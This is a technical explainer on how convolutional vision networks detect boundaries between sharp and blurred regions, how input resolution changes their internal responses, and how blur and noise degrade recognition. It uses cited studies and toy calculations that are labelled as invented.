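The compression step forces all the weights through a few channels, which is very similar to what the factorization does. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be part of the reason the two factors come out so clearly. It cannot be the only reason, since they found similar factors in networks without this step.

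### A calculation with invented numbers

Let H be the response of the high-frequency group on one side of the receptive field, and L the response of the low-frequency group. A detector for fine detail on the left then computes roughly

D = (H_left − H_right) + (L_right − L_left)

In the table, a sharp region gives H = 8 and L = 2, and a blurred region gives H = 1 and L = 6. All the values are invented.

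| Image | H_left | H_right | L_left | L_right | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp left, blurred right | 8 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| Blurred left, sharp right | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −11 |
| Sharp throughout | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Blurred throughout | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sharp left, blank right | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The detector responds strongly to the first image. For the second, the sum is negative, so φ outputs zero. The two sides of a real photograph would never match perfectly, so a uniformly sharp or uniformly blurred photograph would give a D near zero rather than exactly zero.

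A high-low frequency detector is therefore a weak indicator of a whole picture's quality. It responds to a local difference in sharpness, which blurring the entire photograph tends to remove. The two groups that feed it track overall quality more closely. The total H_left + H_right falls from 16 for the sharp image to 2 for the blurred one, while the total for L rises from 4 to 12.

Even these totals depend on what the picture shows, and noise would probably increase H too. D also depends on what the picture shows, so a border between gravel and a painted door could give D = 11 with both in perfect focus.

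The values for L assume that fine detail suppresses the low-frequency group, as it suppresses unit #118 in AlexNet. Gaussian blur adds no coarse detail to an image, so L could not rise from 2 to 6 without this suppression. L would instead be 6 on both sides of the first image and D would be 7, but the detector would still distinguish the two sides. The tuning curves don't show whether the suppression occurs, because each pattern contained only one frequency.

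### From differences in sharpness to object boundaries

The next layer, mixed3b, contains units that combine several cues to detect boundaries between objects, or between an object and its background. Unit 345, for example, responds to vertical boundaries. It receives input from detectors for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, and strong input from high-low frequency detectors along a vertical line.

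Which side is in focus rarely matters for a boundary unit. A cup may be sharp and the kitchen behind it blurred, or the reverse. Unit 345 gives similar positive weights to detectors for fine detail on the left and on the right. In the toy case, the two detectors output φ(D) and φ(−D), which sum to 11 for either arrangement. Without φ, the outputs would be 11 and −11, which cancel.

High-low frequency detectors can also inhibit later units. A sudden change in sharpness across the middle of an object suggests that it is really two objects. A later unit with negative weights on detectors for such a change can respond more strongly to continuous regions. Schubert and colleagues see this arrangement in unit 314, which responds to double boundaries.

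Ranking the units in mixed3b by the L2 norm of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) shows where the signal mainly goes. Eight of the top 20 units help detect boundaries of some kind. The detectors also contribute to units for bumps, curves, textures and other patterns.

The count of eight boundary units out of 20 would be more informative alongside their share of the whole layer. If that share were also 40%, the ranking would show no special connection. The spatial arrangement of the weights is better evidence because it matches the shape of each boundary. But large weights don't show how much a boundary unit depends on differences in sharpness in ordinary photographs, where edges and colours often mark the same boundary.

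### Counterparts in AlexNet and other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50. The detectors appear about 29% of the way through the layers of AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and about 33% of the way through those of InceptionV1 and InceptionV4. In each network, different units respond to different orientations, and together they cover the full circle.

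Factorizing the weights of AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 also recovered a high-frequency and a low-frequency factor in each network, with nearly opposite spatial patterns. Because the circuit recurs across networks, it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, all three networks are convolutional classifiers, so the similarity is little evidence about transformers or networks trained for other tasks.

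A version of AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scenes rather than objects, also has some candidate detectors. Schubert and colleagues expect the detectors to form after training on most practical collections of pictures, but accept that an artificial collection might not produce them. If they still appeared after training on pictures that were entirely in focus, differences in texture alone would be enough to produce them.

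The AlexNet detectors and the blur-contrast boundary units are described in almost the same way, and both appear to be in the same layer, AlexNet's second convolutional layer. Entezari and Bair found theirs by looking at preferred and suppressive patches of photographs. Neither publication cites the other.

Several details of the AlexNet experiment fit the circuit from InceptionV1. Swapping the two sides in the toy calculation changes D from 11 to −11, which predicts that the most suppressive image should be the reverse of the preferred one, as it is for unit #041. Unit #027 prefers texture at the lower left and blur at the upper right, the reverse of #041's preference. The two units therefore respond to opposite directions on the same diagonal, as members of a rotating family would.

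Entezari and Bair also noticed that texture at many orientations can excite a boundary unit, whatever the boundary's orientation. They relate this to a similar finding in the visual cortex of cats. Inputs like the HF-factor, which depends little on orientation, would produce this behaviour.

In AlexNet, the detector is close enough to the pixels that the whole computation can be traced. The first layer consists mostly of filters for stripes and colour contrasts. As a filter for fine stripes moves across a textured region, its output might be 3, −3, 3, −3, which adds up to zero. The function φ replaces the negative values with zero, leaving 3, 0, 3, 0, with a total of 6. Over a blurred region, the total might be 0.4. A second-layer unit can then subtract one region's total from the other's. Without φ, the unit would have no measure of how much texture each region contains.

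The two categories still differ somewhat. Entezari and Bair include boundaries with blank regions, and some of their units may depend on colour as much as on sharpness, such as #203, which responds more strongly to red objects. Their boundary units, including the secondary ones, make up about 20% of Conv2, while high-low frequency detectors make up about 6% of mixed3a, a gap that may be partly due to a looser definition. Testing all the boundary units with the artificial two-sided patterns would show how many are high-low frequency detectors, and the factorized weights could then show how AlexNet builds them.

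### Two-part receptive fields in mice

Entezari and Bair predicted that monkeys would have neurons that detect boundaries between sharp and blurred regions. The closest recent finding is in mice. According to a University of Göttingen press release, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found neurons with two-part receptive fields in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex.

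Researchers trained a model to predict the responses of recorded neurons. They then used it to generate sets of images that looked very different but all excited the same neuron, and confirmed the effect by showing the images to mice. The neuron responded to a texture in one part of its receptive field even when the texture's light and dark elements shifted position, but it needed a fixed pattern in the other part. In the photographs that excited these neurons most, the division between the two parts lined up with object boundaries where spatial frequency changed.

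Classic neurons in this area respond to edges in brightness. Andreas Tolias, quoted by the University of Göttingen, says the two-part neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, the kind of signal needed to separate an object from its background. Schubert and colleagues give the same explanation for the detectors in InceptionV1.

The mouse neurons only partly resemble high-low frequency detectors. A detector combines two groups that each respond to a broad range of textures, while the mouse neurons tolerate changes in only one part of the receptive field and prefer a fixed pattern in the other. That preference has no obvious equivalent in the InceptionV1 circuit. The mouse result makes it more plausible that animals use differences in spatial frequency to find boundaries, but it doesn't show that they do so in the same way as the network.

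It also does not settle the prediction about monkeys. Entezari and Bair mention a major macaque study that concluded that V2, an area between primary visual cortex and V4, is probably not directly involved in encoding shapes defined by texture.

### Features that spread across several units

Since 2021, researchers have increasingly doubted that a single unit is the right thing to study. A network may represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units, which is called superposition. One unit can then respond to several unrelated things.

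Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such combinations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites a layer's activations x as

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

where b is a constant, each d_i is one feature's direction in the space of activations and f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is present. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so only a few have to account for each activation. Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers and examined photographs from the whole range of each feature's activation, not just the top.

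Schubert and colleagues trace input from high-low frequency detectors to boundary units including unit 376 in mixed3b, which prefers fur on one side of the boundary. In Gorton's dictionary, this unit appears to split into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur, both at the same orientation. Perhaps the high-low frequency detectors mainly support the general detector, or they help to identify the fine texture of the fur. The weights to unit 376 do not separate these roles, because they combine everything the unit does.

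Gorton also found curve detectors for orientations that no single unit covered. If some high-low frequency detectors also exist only as combinations of units, a count of fifteen would miss them. Gorton presents the results as early examples rather than a systematic survey, and did not test the circuit that builds the high-low frequency detectors.

A related method, the group crosscoder, could test the symmetry of these features. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) describes a dictionary that learns each feature together with the network's responses to rotated and mirrored copies of the image, using 16 rotations. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature did so after a half turn. High-low frequency detectors should need a full turn, because a half turn swaps their fine and coarse sides. Boundary units that ignore which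 side is sharp should need only a half turn. Gorton applied the method to mixed3b, which contains the boundary units, but testing the high-low frequency detectors would require applying it to mixed3a.

The fifteen detectors may not be separate. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced the single directions in the dictionary with small blocks of directions, so that one feature could vary continuously. They found that InceptionV1's curve detectors all read from one continuous structure rather than representing separate features.

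A simplified high-low frequency detector would behave in the same way. Suppose fine detail increases by g_x for each step to the right and by g_y for each step upwards. A detector that prefers an increase in direction θ then computes

D_θ = g_x cos θ + g_y sin θ

If g_x = 3 and g_y = 4, a detector pointing right responds with 3, one pointing up responds with 4, and one pointing about 53 degrees above the horizontal gives the largest possible response, 5. The two numbers g_x and g_y determine the responses of all fifteen units. The network would then represent the direction and steepness of the change in sharpness, with each unit measuring one component of it. Fel and colleagues demonstrated a continuous structure for curves, so extending it to sharpness is a hypothesis.

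An ablation would test the circuit more directly than further description. Removing the HF-factor from the activations of conv2d2 should weaken all fifteen detectors, whatever their orientation. Replacing the detectors' outputs with their average values should then impair boundary units such as 345, mainly in photographs where a change in sharpness is the only sign of a boundary. Schubert and colleagues did not perform this experiment, and they use weights as evidence for their account of how the network uses the detectors.

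## What changes inside a network when the input resolution changes?

Low resolution usually causes a loss of detail across the whole picture, and high-low frequency detectors are weak indicators of this. "Changing the resolution" can mean three different operations, which complicates the search for units that respond to low resolution.

Shrinking a photograph from 224 pixels a side to 56 gives the network fewer input pixels. Enlarging the small version back to 224 restores the input size but not the lost detail. Pasting the small version onto a blank 224-pixel canvas also restores the input size, but the object covers fewer pixels than in the original, as if it were further away.

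Suppose a bird is 112 pixels wide in the original image, with feather barbs that repeat every 4 pixels and wing bars that repeat every 16.

| Picture | Input size | Width of bird | Frequency of barbs | Frequency of wing bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 224 | 112 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Shrunk | 56 | 28 | lost | 0.25 |
| Shrunk and enlarged | 224 | 112 | lost | 0.0625 |
| Shrunk, on a blank canvas | 224 | 28 | lost | 0.25 |

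A unit with a window 8 pixels wide, tuned to 0.25 cycles per pixel, responds to the barbs in the original picture. In the shrunk picture, its window spans 29% of the bird's width instead of 7%, and it may respond just as strongly to the wing bars. After enlargement, neither pattern is at the frequency the unit is tuned to, so it stops responding. The filter is the same in all three cases, and none of these responses shows that it detects resolution.

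### Enlarged pictures and the layers that process them

In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) separated input size from detail by training convolutional classifiers on three versions of the same photographs. One version was 224 pixels a side, one was 32, and one was shrunk to 32 and then enlarged to 224. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, four networks trained on the 32-pixel version reached 15–46% of their accuracy on the 224-pixel version. With the enlarged version, they reached 64–72%, although enlarging adds no information.

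To see why, they trained linear probes to name the object from each layer of ResNet18, using images that are originally 32 pixels wide. When the network trained on the images at that size, the probes improved over the first two thirds of the layers and then levelled off. When it trained on versions enlarged to 1,024 pixels, the first half of the layers contributed little. Enlarging the images to 224 pixels spread the improvement most evenly across the layers and gave the best accuracy, 92.8%, compared with 84.6% at 32 pixels and 86.8% at 1,024.

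Placing the 32-pixel pictures on a black 160-pixel canvas produced nearly the same pattern across layers as the 32-pixel input, but enlarging them to fill it did not. The number of pixels the object covers therefore matters more here than the input size. In networks whose layers form a simple chain, the probes stopped improving at about the depth where the receptive field became larger than the picture. Richter and colleagues trained a new network for each condition, so their results are better evidence of how training adapts to object size than of how a finished network reacts to a resized picture.

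### Input size against internal size

Shrinking the input of a convolutional network also shrinks its feature maps, the grids of positions at which each layer computes its responses. In *Non-discriminative data or weak model?*, Sandler, Baccash and colleagues (2019) varied image detail and feature-map size separately. MobileNetV3, a compact classifier, scored 75.1% on ImageNet with 224-pixel photographs. Trained on 112-pixel photographs enlarged to 224, it scored 73.3%. Using the 112-pixel photographs directly, which also halves the width of every feature map, lowered the score far more, by nearly 8 percentage points according to the paper's text and about 12 according to one of its tables. With 56-pixel photographs, the score fell by 5 points with enlargement and nearly 25 without it.

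The method of enlargement hardly mattered. Even spacing out the original pixels and filling the gaps with zeros worked.

They then built networks whose feature maps stay the same size from the first layer to the last. To fit a large photograph into a small map, they stacked each square block of pixels into the channels of a single position, which kept every pixel. The table gives the accuracy of 32-layer versions, all with the same number of weights.

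| Input size | 7 × 7 feature maps | 14 × 14 feature maps | 28 × 28 feature maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 48.8% | 53.7% | 53.6% |
| 28 | 62.1% | 68.2% | 70.2% |
| 56 | 67.7% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| 224 | 70.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% |

A network with 28 × 28 maps given 56-pixel photographs outperformed one with 7 × 7 maps given 224-pixel photographs, which contain 16 times as many pixels. Increasing the input from 56 to 224 pixels added only 3.5 points with the largest maps, while enlarging the maps from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 added 10.2 points with the largest input.

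This holds only up to a point, as Sandler and colleagues acknowledge. With the largest maps, increasing the input from 14 to 56 pixels raised accuracy by 23.5 points, because a 14-pixel photograph has lost too much detail for any network to identify a thousand categories reliably. Larger maps also require more computation, since a 28 × 28 map applies the same weights at 16 times as many positions as a 7 × 7 map. Some of the benefit credited to internal size probably comes from this extra computation. Receptive fields that cover less of the picture don't explain the benefit, because accuracy rose slightly, to 75.6%, when Sandler and colleagues widened MobileNetV3's receptive fields to match those of the half-size network.

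Much of the drop in accuracy on small inputs therefore has causes other than missing detail. Such a drop is not evidence that the network has detected low resolution.

### Why a trained network is sensitive to input size

A finished network has another problem with resizing, because its weights suit the sizes it met in training. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, found that the usual preparation of photographs creates a mismatch even when the input size is the same in training and testing. In training, software cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph and resizes it to the input size. In testing, it resizes the whole photograph and keeps the centre. Objects therefore tend to look larger in training. For a square photograph, the ratio of an object's apparent sizes is

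r_test / r_train = s × K_image / K_train

where s is the width of the training crop as a fraction of the photograph, K_image is the width of the resized test photograph before cropping and K_train is the training input size. The standard value of K_image / K_train is about 1.15, and s ranges from 0.28 to 1. If the training crop is half as wide as the photograph, the object appears in testing at about 58% of its training size. The average over all crops is about 80%.

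Testing on larger inputs should correct this. For a network trained at 224 pixels, the formula gives a test size of about 224 / 0.8 = 280 pixels. Of the sizes tested with ResNet-50, 288 worked best, raising accuracy from 77.0% to 78.4%. Replacing the random rectangles with fixed-size crops reduced the best gain from a larger test input to 0.6 points, which supports the explanation.

Input size also changes how much a response at one position affects what the classifier receives. Near its end, ResNet-50 averages each of 2,048 channels over all positions in the feature map and passes the averages to the classifier. There are 49 positions for a 224-pixel input, 4 for a 64-pixel input and 196 for a 448-pixel input. If a channel responds with 8 at one position and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.16 over 49 positions but 2 over 4 positions. The classifier receives a much larger number for the smaller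 input, although the channel's strongest response is the same. With only 4 positions, the channel is also more likely to respond at none of them.

Touvron and colleagues measured both effects. Reducing the input from 224 to 64 pixels raised the share of averages that were exactly zero from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the share above 2 from 1.2% to 11.9%. Increasing it to 448 pixels made the averages less sparse and less spread out. A plot of averaged responses against input size would therefore show units that seem tuned to small or large inputs simply because of the averaging.

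The classifier's weights suit the averages it received in training, so retraining it at the new size can restore the match. The last batch normalization, which rescales each channel to a standard range just before the averaging, was also retrained. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels.

| Test input size | No retraining | Classifier retrained | Classifier and batch normalization retrained |
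|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.4% | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| 224 | 77.0% | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 384 | 77.7% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| 448 | 76.6% | 77.9% | 78.4% |

A simple formula that mapped the new overall distribution of the averages back onto the old one did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it treated all channels alike.

At 64 pixels, retraining the last layers recovers only part of the loss. A ResNet-50 trained and tested at 64 pixels scores 63.2%, so images of that size contain enough detail for a score far above 41.7%. The remaining gap must come largely from the earlier layers, whose filters are tuned to larger objects and finer patterns.

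### Object scale peaks late, and padding reveals input size

Networks can also carry explicit information about size. In *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021) tested whether a linear regression could recover an object's scale, defined as the share of the photograph's area inside a box drawn around the object. They resized every photograph to 299 pixels, so that scale could not be inferred from the input size, and fitted a regression to the averaged channels of each layer. For 441 photographs of albatrosses, they fitted the regression on 70% and tested it on the rest.

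The predictions were scored with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the classifier InceptionV3, R² was negative in the first three of 11 main blocks, reached 0.59 in the fourth and peaked at 0.84 in the ninth (mixed8). It was 0.54 in the last block and negative just before the final probabilities. Photographs of kites and racing cars gave similar results. In ResNet50, R² peaked in the second-to-last block. An untrained InceptionV3 scored close to zero at best, so the network acquires this information in training.

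The paper's abstract places the peak in central layers, but the research group's announcement, MedGIFT's *Paper on scale invariance in deep learning accepted in MAKE journal*, places it in deep layers. The measurements fit the announcement better. Graziani and colleagues attribute the poor results in early layers to receptive fields too narrow to cover whole parts of objects.

The regression may rely partly on the amount of background rather than measuring size directly, since an albatross that fills the frame shows its eye and beak, while a distant one leaves room for sea and sky. The information still carries over to another task. Cutting InceptionV3 off after mixed8 reduced the average error in predicting the area of cell nuclei in microscope images from 82 to 55 pixels.

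Zero padding, the border of zeros that convolutional layers add around their input, can also make input size decodable from a network's features. Units respond differently near this border, which takes up 36% of the positions in a 10 × 10 grid but only 19% in a 20 × 20 grid. Graziani and colleagues used pictures of random noise, which have no objects or scale and the same detail per pixel at every size. A regression fitted to five of these pictures predicted the width of 20 others almost perfectly from InceptionV3's first main block. The regression failed when they averaged only the positions whose receptive fields lay entirely inside the picture. A probe that decodes "resolution" from pictures of different input sizes may therefore be measuring the effect of padding.

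### Finding the original resolution of an enlarged picture

When input size stays constant, a network can decode a picture's resolution only from cues in its pixels. In *Latent Image and Video Resolution Prediction Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kansabanik and Barbu (2024) wanted to detect video that someone has enlarged and passed off as high-resolution. They shrank pictures 1,080 pixels high to one of several smaller heights and enlarged them again. They then trained small convolutional networks to identify each picture's height before any enlargement, choosing from six classes that ranged from 144 to 1,080 pixels.

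One network examined patches of 64 by 64 pixels around corners and other textured points. It classified 95% of the test images correctly, compared with about 17% for guessing. A version that processed the whole picture but read its output only at those points reached 97%. In a related experiment, which predicted the amount of shrinking as a continuous number, R² fell from 0.92 to 0.67 when the network averaged its output over the whole picture. Flat areas, such as blank walls, look almost the same at any resolution.

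The cue clearly exists, but what it consists of is less certain. An enlarged image lacks detail, but it can also contain regular traces because its new pixels are calculated from their neighbours. Kansabanik and Barbu left comparing resizing methods to future work, so their networks may have learned the traces of one method. Their dataset was also small, with 500 images and 28 videos before it was split into training and test sets. They trained the networks only for this task, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary classifier contains units for it.

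### Transformers that accept different input sizes

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes information between the tokens in every layer. *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven*, a 2025 paper, points out that a patch of fixed width covers a different amount of the scene after resizing, so the input is already unfamiliar when the network turns patches into tokens.

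Among vision-language models that accept variable input sizes, some change the token grid with the size and others cut the image into a varying number of tiles (*Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, 2026). The grid and the number of tiles change in whole steps, so a slight resize can alter both the pixels and the layout of the computation. A jump in a unit's tuning curve could therefore come from an extra row of tokens.

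*ReDT* (2026) measures changes across whole layers of VGGT-Ω, a transformer that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. The model's features shift when the input size differs from the base size, but the number of directions needed to account for 99% of their energy stays almost constant. These layer-wide measurements do not identify units that respond most strongly to one resolution.

The clearest sign that a network will use input size when training rewards it comes from a problem that *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)* (2026) describes. An earlier model in the same series learned to reproduce the outputs of several existing image networks, two of them at one input size and another at a larger one. Because the input size indicated which outputs to reproduce, the model learned to switch its representations when the size changed. Training it to reproduce all the networks at both sizes fixed the problem.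 The report does not trace the switch to particular units, and the cue could have been the number of tokens, the borders or the apparent size of objects.

### Is there a unit for resolution itself?

No published study appears to demonstrate a single unit selective for resolution itself, either in convolutional classifiers or in transformers that accept variable input sizes. Such a study may exist, and the lack of one would be only weak evidence that there are no such units.

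The nearest single-unit result concerns object scale. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, looked for channels that respond to the same feature at two sizes. Each block of ResNet18 adds its input to its own output, so a channel can combine a small version of a feature from the input with a larger version that the block computes. Longon generated the preferred image of each channel before and after the block's calculation, and accepted a channel if it met two conditions:

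- enlarging the input channel's preferred image twofold increased the response that the block computed
- after the addition, the responses to the two preferred images differed by less than a factor of 1.5

In each of two middle blocks, about 18% of the channels passed, 23 in one and 46 in the other. Longon then replaced their responses with average values and had the network classify photographs enlarged by various amounts. Compared with ablating random channels, this harmed classification slightly but consistently more on enlarged photographs than on normal ones. These channels tolerate changes in scale, which is nearly the opposite of being selective for resolution, and Longon tested them only with generated images.

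Larger catalogues may be a better place to look for features that respond to resolution. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) labels sparse-autoencoder features from all layers of several vision transformers, and people rated these features as easier to interpret than single neurons. Researchers would still need to measure a tuning curve for any feature labelled as responding to resolution.

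Such a test could start with units already known to prefer blur. The toy unit that explained the peak at intermediate blur has a weight of 1 on coarse contrast at 0.05 cycles per pixel and −2 on fine contrast at 0.2. Halving a picture's resolution and enlarging it again keeps both frequencies, so the response stays at −1. Reducing the resolution to a quarter removes everything above 0.125, including the fine contrast, but leaves the coarse contrast intact, so the response rises to 1. No Gaussian blur raises it above about 0.75, because any blur strong enough to remove the fine contrast also weakens the coarse. A unit that appears to detect blur could therefore respond even more strongly to lost resolution. One could test whether AlexNet's unit #118 does so by showing the network photographs shrunk by different factors and enlarged to 227 pixels, and recording the unit's response away from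 the borders.

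## What do degraded images do to the units of a recognition network?

Unit #118 would probably respond differently to lower-resolution photographs, but so would nearly every other unit in the classifier. Degrading an image can also change the label the network predicts.

### Accuracy under blur, noise and compression

In 2016, Dodge and Karam degraded 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each category, and gave them to four classifiers, including a version of AlexNet and the deeper VGG16, which has 13 convolutional layers. Even moderate blur lowered the accuracy of all four considerably. Noise did similar damage, and at a standard deviation of 90, on pixel values from 0 to 255, average accuracy was below 20%, although people could still recognise the pictures easily. JPEG compression did much less harm. Accuracy began to fall only when the quality setting, which runs up to 100, dropped below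 10.

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) measured VGG16's accuracy on blurred photographs. They resized each photograph to 384 pixels on its shorter side, blurred it, and resized it again for the network. They imitated an out-of-focus lens by averaging the pixels within a disc. The table shows how often the correct category was among the network's five best guesses.

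| Picture | Resized to 128 pixels | Resized to 256 pixels | Resized to 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 76.1% | 90.9% | 90.8% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 68.5% | 81.5% | 66.9% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 53.3% | 61.0% | 22.5% |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 8 | 30.2% | 17.4% | 3.4% |

When a photograph is blurred with a disc of radius 8, accuracy drops from 61.0% at 256 pixels to 22.5% at 512, although the larger version contains no less information. The larger version spreads the same blur over more pixels, with a radius of about 11 instead of 5, and leaves less detail at the frequencies the filters are tuned to. For the heaviest blur, the smallest version gives the best result.

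Blur also made VGG16's predictions less certain. Vasiljevic and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a network puts nearly all its probability on one category and high when it spreads it across many. Average entropy rose from 1.18 for sharp pictures to 3.80 for defocus of radius 8. Assuming natural logarithms, these values correspond to even splits among about 3 and about 45 categories. A program could use high entropy as a warning and ask for another photograph. But a sharp picture of an unfamiliar object could also raise entropy, so the rise does not mean that the network has detected blur.

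The standard test for newer networks is ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 19 kinds of degradation at five strengths each. *SwordBench* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. Accuracy fell visibly from the third strength upwards with Gaussian noise, and from the fourth with shot noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor. The effect of blur varies more between versions of CLIP. According to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Tu and colleagues compared 84 versions and found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on the encoder's architecture.

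DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabeled images, seems fairly stable when images are degraded. In a test on 100 photographs, *Align & Invert* (2025) found that the encoder's features for visibly blurred or low-resolution versions stayed close to those for the originals. Pretraining on very large collections may be part of the reason. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that adapting a network pretrained this way can produce a much more robust network than training from scratch.

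None of these results are directly comparable with the accuracies from 2016, because similar features do not guarantee a correct answer. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests both encoders on compression, defocus and noise, but it also measures how far the features move, not how many errors result. CLIP dates from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, so these recent tests provide little evidence about the newest encoders.

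### How a slight early change becomes a large late one

Dodge and Karam also examined VGG16's internal responses to a photograph of a Persian cat, which the network misclassified as a toy poodle after a blur of σ = 2. The blur changed the responses of the first convolutional layer only slightly, but it greatly changed those of the last.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose one first-layer unit responds with 10 to the outline of a bird and another responds with 2 to its feather barbs. A blur of σ = 1 pixel keeps 95% of the amplitude at 0.05 cycles per pixel and 29% at 0.25, so the responses fall to 9.5 and 0.58. If the two responses are the coordinates of a point, the blur moves it by only 15% of its distance from the origin. A later unit for feathers then computes

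φ(4 × barbs − 0.5 × outline)

The feather unit outputs 3 for the sharp bird. For the blurred bird, its sum is −2.43, which φ turns into 0. Most of the first layer's activity came from the outline, which survived the blur, but the feather unit depended on the small part that was lost. A unit for smooth plastic, with the opposite weights, goes from 0 to 2.43. The next layer therefore receives no evidence of feathers and some evidence of plastic, and its units can magnify the error in the same way.

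One of these later units responds to feathers and the other to smooth plastic, so neither detects image quality. The second would also respond to a plastic toy in perfect focus.

Dodge and Karam found that noise activated many units in VGG16's first layer. In an image of a plain wall, noise can activate filters for fine stripes, so the later layers receive much the same input as they would from a finely textured wall.

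The early change looks smaller by some measures than by others. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet to sort sharp photographs into 16 broad categories. The correlation between its responses to sharp and blurred copies of the same photograph was 0.76 in the first layer and fell gradually through the other convolutional layers. Vasiljevic and colleagues recorded only whether each VGG16 channel was on or off at each position. For their example photograph, the sharp and blurred patterns differed at every depth examined, including the earliest. This method counts a drop from 0.1 to 0 as a complete change, so it can show large differences where response strengths have barely changed.

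### Which filters cost the network its accuracy

A unit's response can change drastically without affecting the network's answer, if later layers give that unit little weight. Borkar and Karam (2017), in *DeepCorrect*, therefore ranked filters by the accuracy that the network regains when one of them works as if the picture were clean. They ran the network on a degraded picture, replaced one filter's output with its output for the clean original, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation. The correction priority of filter j in layer i is

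τ(i, j) = p_swap(i, j) − p_base

where p_base is the network's accuracy on degraded pictures and p_swap is its accuracy after the replacement. If a network identifies 1,200 of 5,000 blurred pictures, and 1,250 once a filter has its clean output back, then τ for that filter is 1 percentage point. Borkar and Karam calculated τ for every convolutional filter, using 5,000 photographs.

In AlexNet, restoring the highest-priority half of the filters in any single layer recovered much of the lost accuracy. Under blur, the highest-priority filters in the first layer were mostly colourless stripe detectors. Under noise, the top half also included filters for patches of colour. This makes sense because blur softens edges but leaves broad areas of colour alone, while noise disturbs both.

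A filter with a high τ is one whose normal output the network needs and the degradation spoils. A useful blur detector would be almost the opposite. If a filter's response to blur helped later layers compensate, replacing it with the clean response would remove information those layers use and lower accuracy, so τ would be negative. Borkar and Karam rank filters from highest to lowest τ, so such a filter would be at the bottom of their list.

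The ranking can also miss filters that matter only in combination. Suppose a later unit needs input from two filters and blur suppresses both. Restoring either one alone changes nothing, so both get a τ of zero, although restoring them together would bring back the unit's response.

Borkar and Karam then added correction units to AlexNet. A correction unit is a small stack of convolutional layers that takes the outputs of the top-ranked filters in a layer and adds an adjustment to them. They corrected 75% of the filters in the first two layers and 50% in the other three. They trained the correction units, which have about 2.8 million weights, on clean and degraded pictures and left AlexNet's own weights unchanged. For comparison, they also fine-tuned AlexNet by continuing to train all 61 million of its weights on similar pictures.

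The table gives the percentage of first guesses that were correct, averaged over degradation strengths. The original AlexNet scores 56.9% on clean images.

| Method | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original AlexNet | 23.1% | 23.8% |
| Restoring the picture first, then AlexNet | 21.9% | 50.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 46.0% | 48.9% |
| Correction units | 50.7% | 50.9% |

To check whether the extra layers would help wherever they were attached, Borkar and Karam also trained correction units on the lowest-ranked filters. Correcting the top-ranked half of a layer's filters worked better than correcting the bottom 75%, so the ranking identifies filters that matter more.

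The correction units learned from category labels rather than clean responses, so the gain does not prove that they restore what blur removed. They may instead produce a substitute that the later layers can use. The same units also handle every strength of blur without receiving the strength as an input, so they may have to estimate it from the filter outputs. This makes them a promising place to look for units that represent blur.

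### What training on degraded pictures changes

Vasiljevic and colleagues fine-tuned VGG16 with three passes through a mixture of sharp and defocused photographs. Accuracy on defocus of radius 8 rose from 61.0% to 87.0%, while accuracy on sharp photographs fell by only 0.3 points. Most of the original loss of accuracy therefore came from the network's lack of training on blur, since the blurred photographs still contained enough information to identify the objects.

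After fine-tuning only on defocus of radius 8, the network reached 88.4% accuracy on that blur but 16.1% on sharp photographs. A sharp photograph contains all the coarse information in its blurred copy, so presumably the fine detail, which the new training never included, disrupted the responses. The benefit of mixed training also depended on the type of blur. Training with defocus raised accuracy on simulated camera shake from 69.0% to 80.8%, but slightly lowered it on horizontal motion blur, which removes detail in only one direction.

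Jang and Tong found that training on blurred images shifted units towards lower spatial frequencies, which helps to explain these gains. They argue that networks trained only on clear photographs depend too heavily on fine detail. Part of their evidence comes from hybrid pictures, such as the outline of a bottle filled with the texture of a clock. Networks trained on clear photographs usually classified these pictures by texture, whereas those trained on the strongest mixture of blur classified them by shape more than 60% of the time.

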